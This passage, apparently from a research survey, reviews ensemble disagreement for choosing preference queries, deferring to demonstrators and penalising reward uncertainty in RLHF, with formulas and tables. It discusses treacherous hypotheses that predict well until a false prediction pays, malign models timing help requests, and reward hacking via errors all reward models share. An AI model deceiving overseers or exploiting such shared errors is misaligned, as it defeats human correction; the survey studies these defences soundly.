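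Gleave and Irving considered three explanations: the committee's disagreement was a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty, the rules turned that disagreement into a poor score, or all the comparisons were about equally informative.

They thought uncertainty sampling failed because it favoured pairs on which people's answers are close to random, the old problem of noisy items. The variance rule should largely avoid such pairs. Information gain would probably not have done much better than variance. It divides the variance by $\bar p(1-\bar p)$, and because the reward model was well calibrated and 62% accurate, the model's typical prediction was not far from 0.5. The denominator is 0.236 at 0.62 and 0.25 at 0.5, so information gain and variance would rank most pairs in nearly the same order.

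To test the disagreement itself, they needed to know the correct probability for each comparison. They trained one model on the full human dataset, treated its predictions as the truth and drew artificial labels from them. Then they trained committees on part of this data and checked whether the members disagreed more where the committee's prediction was further from the truth. They measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 if disagreement and error put the comparisons in the same order, and 0 if the two are unrelated. The correlation was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42.

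Gleave and Irving concluded that the committee's uncertainty estimates were poor and were largely to blame. But even a perfect committee would not reach a correlation of 1 between disagreement and error, because its average prediction will sometimes be right where the members disagree. If the members' predictions are twice as spread out on one half of the comparisons as on the other, and the errors follow a normal distribution with exactly that spread, the rank correlation is only about 0.35. A result of 0.36 could therefore come from a bad committee, or from a good one on a dataset where most comparisons are similarly informative.

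They suspected that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Fine-tuning works with few labels because the model already represents most of what the task requires and changes only a little, so the members keep the same blind spots. If the pretrained model does not represent whether a summary is faithful to the post, a new last layer cannot supply that information, and every member will overrate the same fluent but false summaries. Resampling the comparisons does not fix this, and in their experiments it made no significant difference to the correlation.

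On this view, staying close to the pretrained model reduces the number of labels needed, but it also removes the disagreement that a committee uses to choose them. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several smaller models separately, or building uncertainty into the pretrained model. They did not compare their committee with one whose members were pretrained separately, so the diagnosis remains a plausible guess.

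### Questions about behaviour the system has abandoned

Hu and colleagues offered a different explanation that applies to systems that store their experience, as *PEBBLE* does. A simulated robot that has learned to walk may still have thousands of early falls stored. The committee might disagree most about which of two falls is better. A person's answer would improve the reward model's judgement of falls, but the robot no longer falls, so the answer would hardly affect what it learns next. Hu and colleagues call this query-policy misalignment.

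In one demonstration, a system had to move across a square to a goal and received only eight comparisons. Both disagreement and random choice from all stored clips often picked clips far from anywhere the current policy went. The system learned faster when the comparisons came from recent clips.

A short piece of theory explains why errors elsewhere might not matter. The value of an action is the total future reward it leads to, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ at each step. Suppose the reward model's average error is $\epsilon$ on the situations and actions that the current policy produces. Suppose also that the algorithm estimates values under the learned reward with an average error of $\alpha$. Its average error about the true values is then at most

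$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, as in their experiments, a reward error of 0.01 per step can add as much as 1 to the error in the values. The formula does not include errors about behaviour that the policy never produces. But it only covers how well the system evaluates its current policy, so it does not guarantee that the system will identify a better one.

Their fix picks pairs at random from the most recent runs, usually the last ten, and trains a single reward model instead of a committee. The full method also draws half of the policy's training data from recent experience and cuts each labelled pair of clips into many shorter pairs to get more training data. The table compares the full method with *PEBBLE*, using averages over five runs with a program as the oracle.

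| Task | Comparisons | *PEBBLE* | Hu and colleagues | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
| Opening a door (success rate) | 3,000 | 80% | 84% | 100% |

The new method had a higher average in all 15 comparisons that Hu and colleagues list, but the results varied a lot between runs. On four-legged walking, the standard deviation was about 300 for both methods.

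The table also mixes the effects of all three changes. On three of the tasks, Hu and colleagues changed only the choice of queries, and the results were clearly better than *PEBBLE*'s. In another test, they took 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole store instead of recent runs, and performance fell. These results are good evidence that recent clips are better than old ones, at least for these robots. They don't show whether a committee could choose well among the recent clips.

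Misalignment also cannot explain why disagreement failed to help in three cases. The 2017 method took its clips from the policy's recent behaviour, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that methods that learn only from current behaviour do not have this problem. Ibarz and colleagues took their later clips from the latest round of training, and Gleave and Irving had a fixed dataset and no policy.

Asking only about current behaviour risks leaving the reward model's mistakes uncorrected. Clarke describes a circular problem in which the reward model wrongly gives a situation a low reward, the system avoids that situation, and the person never gets a chance to correct the mistake. A learner stuck at the wrong threshold in Dasgupta's example has the same difficulty. Hu and colleagues reply that exploration should come from the policy and not use up scarce human answers. Their policies had a built-in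 incentive to act unpredictably, and performance suffered when the researchers removed it.

### Recent, uncertain and varied queries

In 2025, Feng and colleagues put a committee back into the method and tried to fix three problems together. Their algorithm chooses each batch of queries in three steps:

1. It samples stored runs that the current policy would be likely to produce. For each run, it adds up the log-probabilities that the policy gives to the actions taken, and drops every run that scores below average. An old run can still qualify if the policy would behave the same way now.
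2. It discards every pair of clips on which all three reward networks prefer the same clip. It ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability.
3. It groups the top pairs by how their predicted rewards differ over time, and asks about one pair from each group.

They tested this method on seven tasks, with budgets of 200 to 10,000 comparisons and five runs each. It did better than *PEBBLE* and four other methods on most tasks, but slightly worse than Hu and colleagues' method on cheetah running. On door opening, all the methods ended at about the same level, although this one needed only about 2,760 comparisons.

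Part of the gain came from timing. Because the third step often leaves fewer queries per batch, the algorithm spreads its budget over a longer stretch of training. When Feng and colleagues spread out the other methods' queries similarly on a four-legged walking task, all of them improved, but the new method stayed ahead. Removing any one of the three steps made the results worse. So a committee's disagreement does seem to help with simulated robots, as long as the candidates are relevant to the current policy and the batch is varied.

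It is less clear whether this holds for human answers. The second step would discard the earlier committee B, with predictions of 0.99 and 0.81, because both members prefer the same option. If people answer as the models predict, a label for B carries more information than one for committee A, which the step would keep. With a simulated teacher who sometimes made mistakes, the method did slightly worse than Hu and colleagues' random choice among recent clips. In the only human test, one person tried to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave a hind leg. After 150 comparisons, the robot succeeded in all ten trials with the new method and hardly stood up with *PEBBLE*.

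### What the earlier literature already contained

Most of these problems have precedents in the older work on committees and experimental design.

| Problem | Later study | Earlier work on it | Cited in the later study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members too similar | Gleave and Irving | Krogh and Vedelsby; Melville and Mooney | No |
| Noisy items | Gleave and Irving | Houlsby and colleagues | No, but it cites newer work on the two kinds of uncertainty |
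| Redundant batches | Clarke | Kirsch and colleagues | Yes |
| Redundant batches | Feng and colleagues | Kirsch and colleagues | No, but it cites robotics work on batches |
| Informative cases too rare | Clarke | Attenberg and Provost | No |
| Queries irrelevant to the goal | Hu and colleagues | MacKay; Cohn and colleagues; Roy and McCallum | No |

Two of the causes are new. Committee members in the 1990s did not start from a shared pretrained model, so any similarity had to come from the data or the training method. The older work on irrelevant queries assumed that the set of inputs that mattered was fixed, but in reinforcement learning that set changes as the policy improves. Density weighting could make queries less relevant in this setting, because a large store of experience consists mostly of old behaviour.

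Gleave and Irving cite the 1992 paper by Seung and colleagues and describe query by committee by name. The studies by Clarke, by Shin and colleagues, by Hu and colleagues, and by Feng and colleagues do not cite that paper, and none of the five studies cites the 1997 theorem. Clarke's study and the one by Shin and colleagues draw on the Bayesian side of the literature through Houlsby and colleagues.

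The missing references mattered in practice in at least one case. Krogh and Vedelsby's formula splits the members' average squared error into the committee's error and the disagreement between members. For a large committee drawn at random from the true posterior, each part should be about half of the total, because the truth is then like one more member. If the members are too alike, disagreement makes up much less than half. Gleave and Irving knew the probabilities behind their artificial labels, so they could have measured both parts and tested their diagnosis without pretraining another model.

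## Disagreement as a reason to defer or to hold back, 2020 to 2026

Since about 2020, alignment researchers have used disagreement between models to decide what a system should do, as well as which labels to request. A rule for choosing actions has to be more cautious than a rule for choosing queries, because a bad choice of action can do harm rather than just waste a label.

### Acting only where the hypotheses agree

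In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) designed a program that learns to imitate a demonstrator and hands decisions back to them when it is unsure. Earlier theory assumed that the environment restarts after each attempt, which undoes any damage. Cohen and colleagues allowed no restarts, so one mistake can change everything that follows.

Each hypothesis gives a probability to every action the demonstrator might take next. At each step the program does the following:

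1. It ranks the hypotheses by posterior probability. It keeps a hypothesis if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the total for that hypothesis and all those ranked above it.
2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives it.
3. It picks an action with these probabilities. They usually add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability it asks the demonstrator to act.

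If $\Pi^\alpha$ is the set of kept hypotheses and $h$ is the history so far, the probability of a query is

$$\theta=1-\sum_a\min_{\pi\in\Pi^\alpha}\pi(a\mid h).$$

Suppose one kept hypothesis gives a left turn a probability of 0.7 and another gives it 0.6. The program uses the lower probability for each action, so it turns left with probability 0.6, turns right with probability 0.3 and asks with the remaining probability of 0.1. If both hypotheses gave 0.5, it would never ask, because the remaining uncertainty would be aleatoric. The idea of taking the minimum came from a pessimistic reinforcement learner that Cohen and Hutter described in 2020.

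With two hypotheses whose predictions are always certain, this rule is the same as the 1997 rule, which queries when two committee members disagree. With more hypotheses, it is closer to the region of uncertainty that Atlas and colleagues defined, because a single kept hypothesis that disagrees with the others is enough to cause a query.

Let $w$ be the prior probability of the demonstrator's true policy and $|\mathcal A|$ the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that

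$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\le|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right).$$

The true policy stays among the kept hypotheses forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, so $\alpha$ has to be well below $w$. If there are two actions, $w=1/100$, and $\alpha=1/1000$, that probability is at least 90% and the bound is about 5 trillion.

The program asks far less often than this in practice. In a toy example with about 530,000 hypotheses, it imitated a travel agent who chooses four yes-or-no features of a restaurant for each of three clients. Over 32,768 steps, the clients needed roughly 12,300 recommendations, and the program asked for help with about 490 of them, averaged over 20 runs. The theorem's limit for this example is around $10^{50}$ if all the hypotheses start out equally likely. No client left because of unsuitable recommendations.

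### Compared with the 1997 theorem

| | Freund and colleagues (1997) | Cohen and colleagues (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Situations | Independent draws from one fixed distribution | Any sequence, including one that earlier actions have changed |
| Answers | Always correct | May be random |
| Cause of a query | Two randomly drawn hypotheses disagree | Any kept hypothesis differs from the others |
| Growth of queries with the number of steps $T$ | $\log T$ | At most $T^{2/3}$ |
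| True hypothesis available to the learner | Required | Required |

The growth rate in the last column follows from the cubes in the bound. If the cubes of the query probabilities have a finite sum, the sum of the probabilities can still grow without limit, but no faster than $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ steps. Doubling the number of steps can therefore multiply the number of queries by up to 1.6, whereas under the 1997 theorem it adds at most a fixed number of queries.

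In return, the 2021 result does not require a fixed distribution or noiseless answers, two conditions that reinforcement learning from human feedback breaks. It also covers behaviour during learning, while the 1997 theorem covers only the error at the end. As long as the true policy stays among the kept hypotheses, an event that the demonstrator would almost never cause remains unlikely when the program acts. But the bound on its probability is so weak that, with the two-action numbers above, it drops below 1 only for events that the demonstrator would cause with probability less than about $10^{-7300}$.

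Cohen and colleagues say the main weaknesses of their approach are the realizability condition and the choice of $\alpha$. Setting $\alpha$ requires an estimate of $w$, and they have no general advice on how to get one.

Their review of earlier work mentions neither Seung nor Freund. It does include a 2014 result by Judah and colleagues, which also assumes a realizable problem and a finite VC dimension, and in which the number of labels grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$. It also includes a 2019 experiment by Menda and colleagues, in which the imitator deferred to the demonstrator when an ensemble disagreed enough. So imitation learning research had already used both the logarithmic saving and the committee, although only for environments that restart.

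### How many questions a hostile hypothesis can force

Cohen's forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021) presented the algorithm as an answer to the worry that an AI system searching for good predictors might find a model with goals of its own, which predicts well until it can gain something from a false prediction. Under the consensus rule, such a model cannot choose an action alone. If its prediction differs from that of the true hypothesis, the program queries the demonstrator.

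Paul Christiano, who had led the 2017 work on learning from preferences, replied with a hard case. Suppose there are $N$ hypotheses, of which one is right, and $N$ decisions. At one unknown decision, all the wrong hypotheses select the same disastrous action. At each of the others, a single wrong hypothesis differs from the correct action and the rest match it. The program cannot tell these decisions apart, so it has to query all $N$. The number of queries grows like $1/w$, and Christiano thought $w$ for a model of a person was probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$.

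This resembles Dasgupta's problem of finding a tiny interval, where each label rules out only one possibility. A committee of two random hypotheses would make far fewer queries here, but with $N=1000$ it would have a 99.8% chance of missing the dangerous decision. Requiring every plausible hypothesis to agree takes more queries because it guards against that one case.

Cohen agreed that the dependence on $w$ could be no better than this, and that the proven bound was worse. But he expected most wrong hypotheses to fail early, with each query at first removing a large fraction of them. After that, the number of queries would depend on how probable the treacherous hypotheses are relative to the true one. Christiano answered that if models are a trillion bits long, the true one could easily need 100 bits more than a treacherous one, which would make the ratio about $10^{30}$. Cohen guessed that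 the true one would be shorter, because a treacherous model has to work out the truth and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano was not convinced, since part of a program can take longer to describe than the whole.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a cheaper rule for yes-or-no decisions by a person who is never random. Let $\epsilon$ be an upper limit on the total prior probability of malign hypotheses and $\delta$ a lower limit on that of the true one. The program adds up the prior probability of the surviving hypotheses on each side. It acts if one side leads by more than $\epsilon$ or the other side is empty, and otherwise it asks. This takes roughly

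$$\log\frac1\epsilon+\frac{\epsilon}{\delta}$$

queries. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $\delta=10^{-6}$, that is about a thousand, compared with a million if the number grew like $1/\delta$.

Asking mostly when the two sides are nearly balanced, as the 1992 committee did, reduces the number of queries because each early answer removes about half of the remaining probability. Christiano accepted that this settled how many queries are needed for people who never behave randomly. He still thought $\epsilon/\delta$ might be $2^{100}$ or more, and that running so many hypotheses at once could be a serious problem.

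### Control over when to ask

Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, raised five objections to the approach:

- Running 100 hypotheses is about 100 times slower than running one.
- Separate training runs of a neural network will probably succeed or fail together, so agreement between them is weak evidence.
- The good hypothesis must never fall out of the top set, although no realistic hypothesis predicts a person perfectly.
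- Malign hypotheses can choose when the system asks for help.
- Convergence is so slow that the system might need a person at any point in the future.

Cohen replied that any search for the best hypothesis already has to consider many, so keeping the next-best ones adds little work. Demski answered that deep learning doesn't search this way. It adjusts a single network step by step, so it has no next-best hypotheses to keep.

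To illustrate the third objection, Demski imagined a program that imitates a woman named Sally. By luck, a benign hypothesis predicts her opinions about flowers and a malign one predicts her opinions about butter. If butter suddenly becomes important to her, the benign hypothesis may lose so much probability that it drops out of the top set, leaving only malign ones to agree with each other. Cohen thought there should be benign and malign versions of each lucky guess, so neither kind would gain an advantage. That seems plausible for a search through every short program, but less so for a handful of trained networks.

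The fourth objection, which Demski called the likely "deal-breaker", was that a self-driving car could ask for help in the middle of an evasive manoeuvre. Cohen answered that an imitator copies what the person would do on taking over, so if the person would crash, the imitator would crash even if it didn't ask. A malign hypothesis can also force such a query only once, because its false prediction then rules it out. The timing of one query among a million steps carries about 20 bits of information, and Cohen doubted that this was enough to do serious harm.

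This disagreement is partly about a condition of the theorem. The paper's results on harmful events assume that an action has the same effect whether the program or the demonstrator chose it. A sudden request to take the wheel breaks that condition because it changes what the driver does. Alerting the driver a few steps ahead, as Cohen suggests, would help but would also cause false alarms and more queries.

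One reader of Demski's post proposed BALD as a remedy, sampling hypotheses from a single posterior. That would avoid training 100 networks separately, but only if someone can sample well from a large network's posterior. In the discussion of Cohen's post, Evan Hubinger had likewise pointed to evidence that models from the same training process behave very similarly. In a later paper, *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter argued more broadly that advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction.

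### Training the members to disagree

If separate training runs produce ensemble members that are too similar, researchers can train the members to differ. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) presents a method for doing this when the labelled data support more than one rule. In its running example, every labelled cow stands on grass and every labelled camel on sand. A classifier can then label the training data perfectly by recognising either the animal or the background, and the members of an ordinary ensemble tend to learn whichever is simpler.

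Their network has one shared body and several output layers, called heads. Each head learns to fit the labelled data. The heads also make predictions on unlabelled images from the setting where the classifier will be used, and training reduces the mutual information between each pair of heads:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\,\|\,p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big).$$

Suppose the unlabelled images show cows and camels on grass and sand, with all four combinations equally common. If one head classifies by animal and the other by background, the mutual information between their predictions is zero, because knowing one prediction does not help to guess the other. If both heads classify by background, it is one bit. It is also one bit if the second head always gives the opposite answer to the first, so contradiction alone does not satisfy the objective.

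The method then collects labels for the images where the heads' predictions differ most, and keeps the head that classifies the most of these images correctly. By default it uses two heads and 16 labels. Labeling randomly chosen images can also work, but if the heads disagree on only 5% of images, a random sample of 16 has a 44% chance of including none of them. In experiments where the misleading feature matched the label perfectly in training, the method did better with four labels than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

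Atlas and colleagues had also trained two networks to disagree on unlabelled inputs. The newer method tries to train heads that use different features, which makes a label on an image they disagree about more useful. It cannot find a feature that the heads' shared body does not represent. If neither head has learned the right rule, the labels can only identify which head is less wrong.

### Seeking out disagreement

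Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, used disagreement to decide where a robot should go. Their method, RUNE, adds a bonus to the average reward from the ensemble:

$$r_{\text{total}}=\bar r+\beta_t\,s.$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the reward models' predictions for the current state and action. The weight $\beta_t$ shrinks exponentially during training, so the robot explores at first and later concentrates on the learned reward.

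Ranking queries helps only if the pool contains some informative clips, as it did in Clarke's grid experiment. A robot that looks for states where its reward models disagree should produce more such clips.

Liang and colleagues added the bonus to *PEBBLE*, using three reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting values. With the bonus, *PEBBLE* learned faster on simulated tasks such as closing a door, with 1,000 comparisons, and opening a drawer, with 10,000. The bonus helped more than other exploration methods did. Each result averages five runs, and the teacher was a program that made no mistakes. A simulated robot can, without breaking anything, explore states where the reward models disagree, but a system acting in the real world would have a reason to avoid those states, because nobody has yet judged what it does there.

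### Penalising disagreement

A system trained to earn a high score from a reward model tends to find outputs that the model overrates. Its score keeps rising while the quality of its answers stops improving or falls, a failure known as reward overoptimization or reward hacking. If several reward models make different mistakes, an output that fools one of them may not fool the others. With $K$ reward models, three common ways to combine their scores are the mean, the worst case and the mean with a penalty for variance:

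$$\bar r=\frac1K\sum_k r_k,\qquad \min_k r_k,\qquad \bar r-\lambda\cdot\frac1K\sum_k(r_k-\bar r)^2.$$

The table applies them to four answers, with $\lambda=0.5$ for the penalty. The last column shows the score that RUNE would give with $\beta=1$.

| Answer | Scores from three models | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus penalty | Mean plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
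| Second | 9, 6, 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 8.4 |
| Third | 12, 6, 6 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 10.8 |
| Fourth | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the first, and both cautious scores reverse that order. Every model scores the third answer above the first. The worst-case score therefore ranks it above the first too, but the variance-penalized score does not, because one unusually high score adds as much to the penalty as one unusually low score.

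Coste and colleagues tested such ensembles in 2023, as did Eisenstein and colleagues. According to Afrin and Shihab's *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), this work found that ensembles often reduce overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles helped more when their members already differed before reward-model training than when they came to differ only during it. This supports Gleave and Irving's untested suggestion to pretrain the members separately. But some kinds of bad answer still received too high a score from every member.

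In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, Banerjee and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models with the same settings on the same set of about 50,000 comparisons. The models gave widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. Some of that spread may be harmless, because only the gaps between rewards for answers to the same question matter. Two models can score an answer very differently and still rank all the answers in the same order. A variance penalty on raw scores can therefore lower an answer's reward because of differences that don't affect the ranking.

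Banerjee and Gopalan limited how far training can shift a language model towards or away from answers whose rewards are uncertain, instead of subtracting a penalty. In a simulation where the variance of the reward estimates ranged from 3 to 100, their method cut the standard deviation of the results from 0.13 to 0.04 without changing the average. When the variances were all between 70 and 100, it made little difference. They also proved that their method is less likely than one that ignores variance to make the model worse. The proof assumes that the errors in the estimated rewards average zero and are independent across answers.

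### Errors that every member shares

The fourth answer in the table might be excellent, or it might be a fluent, confidently worded falsehood that deserves a 4 and that all three models overrate by 5. The models' scores are the same in both cases, so every formula gives the same result. The answer ranks first under both cautious scores, as it does under the plain mean.

Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Any amount can be added to an answer's true quality and subtracted from every model's error without changing a single score, so no calculation that uses only the scores can detect a shared error. They also work out how much such errors matter. Suppose each of $J$ models has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the ensemble's error is then

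$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right),$$

and the expected disagreement, measured as the variance between the models' scores, is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho).$$

The two add up to $\sigma^2$, consistent with Krogh and Vedelsby's formula. For a given average error, members that disagree less share more error.

Search makes the shared part of the error worse. When a system generates several candidate answers and returns the one with the highest average score, it is likely to return one that the ensemble overrates. If $v$ is the variance of the ensemble's error and the errors have tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, the expected overstatement for the highest-scoring of $n$ candidates is at most $\sqrt{2v\ln n}$, apart from any error that is the same for every answer to the question. The table gives this bound for $\sigma^2=1$.

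| Ensemble | Variance of its error | Expected disagreement | Limit with 16 candidates | Limit with 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1 | 0 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Three models, independent errors | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Three models, correlation 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.9 | 3.0 |
| 100 models, correlation 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.495 | 1.7 | 2.6 |

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, no number of models does better than two independent ones would. Going from three models to 100 lowers the upper limit on the overstatement by 13%, but searching through 1,000 candidates instead of 16 more than cancels that reduction. The actual overstatement can be smaller than these limits, which assume that the errors keep the same spread during the search. Reinforcement learning may break that assumption, because it changes the system to produce more of whatever scored well before.

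The other methods also miss errors that all members share. If all the hypotheses it has kept make the same mistake, the consensus imitator acts without making a query, which is why the proof assumes that the true policy is among them. RUNE gives no bonus for visiting a state that every reward model scores wrongly in the same way. A committee that picks queries by disagreement would rank the fourth answer last, so nobody would be asked to check it.

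Finding a shared error requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a person's judgement or a program that can check the answer, and that evidence has errors too. Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in the outside judgement looks exactly like an error shared by all the models. Noise with a variance of 0.5 makes the three correlated models in the table appear to have an ensemble error of 1.17 instead of 0.67, while their disagreement stays the same. Using two outside judgements with unrelated errors removes this distortion, but judgements from two similar language models would not qualify. For human labels, this means having two people independently judge some of the same answers, including answers on which the reward models agree.

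## New guarantees for choosing comparisons, 2023 to 2026

The 1997 theorem did not cover random answers, which are normal when people compare two options. Since 2023, theorists have proved bounds for preference queries whose answers follow the Bradley-Terry model or a similar one. Most of this work assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the last-layer features of a frozen language model. It also measures uncertainty with a confidence region, a set of weights that contains the true ones with high probability, instead of the committee used in older work.

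### What one comparison measures

Let $z$ be the difference between two answers' features and $\theta$ the true weights, so the reward gap is $\Delta=\theta^\top z$. Let $p$ be the probability that a person prefers the first answer. In their statistical survey, Liu and colleagues give the Fisher information of one comparison as

$$p(1-p)\,zz^\top.$$

Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine a parameter. With many labels, the covariance of the estimated weights is roughly the inverse of the total Fisher information. A comparison is most informative about the weights when the two answers have very different features and each is about equally likely to be preferred. For a fixed difference in features, a comparison where one answer is preferred with probability $p=0.8$ carries 64% as much information as one at $p=0.5$, and a comparison at $p=0.99$ carries 4%.

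If many people judge the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap after $n$ judgments is $1/\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}$. Near-ties therefore need the fewest labels to measure the gap to a given precision, but the most labels to find out which answer is better, because the gap is so small. The table shows both label counts for a single pair, with 95% confidence about the winner.

| Probability $p$ | Reward gap | Answers for a standard error of 0.1 in the gap | Answers to find the winner if the size of the gap is known | Minimum average if it is unknown |
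|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 400 | 6,800 | 10,600 |
| 0.80 | 1.39 | 625 | 7 | 11 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 10,100 | 1 | 3 |

The fourth column assumes a majority vote. The last column follows from a lower bound that Zhao and Jun (2026) prove in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. A method that has to be right with probability $1-\delta$, whatever $p$ is, needs on average at least

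$$\frac{\ln\frac{1}{2.4\,\delta}}{(1-H(p))\ln 2}$$

answers for one pair, where $H(p)$ is the entropy in bits. At $p=0.51$ the entropy is almost exactly one bit, so the answers look like tosses of a fair coin.

### Which answer is better, and by how much

The number of answers needed also grows at different rates for the two tasks. At $p=0.8$, reducing the chance of picking the wrong winner from 5% to 0.05% raises the minimum number of answers from 11 to 35. Estimating a gap 100 times more precisely takes 10,000 times as many answers. No way of choosing queries can change the second rate, because $p(1-p)$ is at most one quarter and total information therefore grows at most in proportion to the number of answers.

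The fast rate for finding the winner depends on the gap Δ, because the number of comparisons needed grows like $1/\Delta^2$ as the gap shrinks. A pool with gaps arbitrarily close to zero has unbounded noise, and Castro and Nowak had already shown that exponential savings disappear in that case.

Which task matters depends on how the developers use the reward model. A system that generates several answers and returns the highest-scoring one only needs the right order. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty of strength $\tau$ for moving away from the original language model, and the size of the gap between rewards then matters too. Liu and colleagues show that the best policy multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\tau}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward. With $\tau=1$, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better answer over the worse one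 by 2.7, and a gap of 2 multiplies them by 7.4.

The survey also treats the choice of annotator as part of the design. In one common model, each annotator has a reliability $\beta$ that multiplies the reward gap. With $\beta=2$, the gap of 0.04 becomes 0.08, and the minimum number of answers needed to find the winner falls from 10,600 to about 2,650. For close pairs, finding a more reliable annotator might therefore save more answers than any rule for choosing comparisons.

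### When random prompts leave a constant gap

Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, studied a learner with a fixed set of prompts that can ask for a comparison between any two answers to any prompt. After $T$ labels, it picks the answer with the highest estimated reward for each prompt. They measured its loss on the worst prompt:

$$R(T)=\max_x\big[\text{reward of the best answer to }x-\text{reward of the chosen answer}\big].$$

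Their first theorem is that choosing prompts at random can, with high probability, leave this loss at a constant level. The proof constructs an example. Suppose there are 10,000 prompts, each with answers A and B. On 9,999 ordinary prompts, the feature difference between A and B is $(1,0)$. On one odd prompt, it is $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. The true weights point midway between these two directions, so A's reward is 9.2 higher than B's on every prompt, and people choose A 99.99% of the time.

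With 500 random labels, there is a 90% chance that the learner never sees the odd prompt and that every answer is A. In that case, the best-fitting weights, limited to the same length as the true ones, lie entirely on the first feature. They give B the higher reward on the odd prompt, and the learner loses 9.2 there. One correct label of each kind would have been enough to recover the true weights exactly. Das and colleagues' algorithm would choose the odd prompt by its second query, because no other prompt involves the second feature.

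This result applies only when there are far fewer labels than prompts, and it measures the loss only on the worst prompt, so it doesn't show that random sampling fails in general. Averaged over all 10,000 prompts, the loss is 0.0009. The difficulty resembles Attenberg and Provost's rare classes, except that here the features reveal the rare case before anyone labels it. When they do, scanning the pool for unusual feature differences takes little compute, and the theorem is a good argument for doing so. The theorem has little bearing on a pool in which every important feature appears often.

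### A bound for the worst prompt

The second theorem covers Das and colleagues' algorithm. At each step it fits the weights to all the answers so far and adds up the Fisher information, plus a small constant matrix, into a matrix $H$. It then asks about the prompt and pair of answers with the largest

$$\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},$$

which measures the width of the confidence interval for that reward gap. This is close to a step-by-step version of G-optimal design.

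The theorem assumes Bradley-Terry answers, a reward that is exactly linear in $d$ known features, and limits on the length of the feature vectors and of the weights. If the weights have length at most $S$, then with high probability, leaving out constants and logarithms,

$$R(T)\lesssim S^{3/2}\,d\,\sqrt{\frac{\kappa}{T}},\qquad \kappa=\max\frac{1}{p(1-p)}.$$

The maximum covers every comparison and every set of weights the learner considers possible.

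Like the 1997 proof, this one bounds a total, here the sum of the squared widths over $T$ queries. The loss on any prompt is at most the error in the estimated gap between the best answer and the chosen one. That error is at most the width for that comparison times a slowly growing factor. The algorithm always queries the comparison with the largest width, so no prompt has a comparison with a larger width. Each answer shrinks the confidence region in the direction of the query, which limits the sum to about $\kappa d\log T$. The average squared width therefore falls roughly as $1/T$, and the loss falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$.

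Unlike in the 1997 proof, a query yields less information as the region shrinks, because the noise in the answers stays the same. Halving the bound takes four times as many labels.

If the largest possible gap is 5, $\kappa$ is about 150, and the bound requires 38 times as many labels as it would for near-ties. Part of this increase is an artefact of the proof, which relies on estimating the size of each gap even though the learner only has to choose the better answer. For a pair at $p=0.99$, one label is usually enough to choose correctly, but measuring the gap takes thousands. With 4,096 features, $S=1$ and the smallest possible $\kappa$, the bound would require almost seven billion labels for a loss of 0.1, even without the other constants and the logarithms.

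In their language model tests, Das and colleagues left out the factor $p(1-p)$ to save computation. Without this factor, the answers don't affect which question comes next, so a project could choose all its questions in advance.

They also prove a version that does not assume a linear reward. The algorithm keeps a set of all preference functions that fit the answers well enough, and asks about the comparison on which two members of the set differ most. This adds a measure of the size of the disagreement to Atlas and colleagues' region of uncertainty. The loss, measured in probability of winning, again falls like $1/\sqrt T$, but the dependence on $\kappa$ is worse for Bradley-Terry answers.

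### The case against D- and G-optimal design

Zhao and Jun object that D- and G-optimal designs consider only how wide the confidence intervals are and ignore where they lie. Their learner has to find the winner of every pair in a fixed pool. Once the interval for a pair lies entirely above or below zero, that pair's winner is settled, however wide the interval is.

The earlier committees A and B illustrate the difference. A's members put the reward gap at −0.4 and 0.4, and B's put it at 1.5 and 4.6. If each pair marks the ends of a confidence interval, G-optimal design selects B's query, because B's interval is almost four times as wide. Zhao and Jun's criterion would select A's, because B's winner is already clear. Information gain also selected B's query, so it can disagree with Zhao and Jun's criterion even when the learner has represented the noise correctly, because the two serve different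 goals.

Their main algorithm works in rounds:

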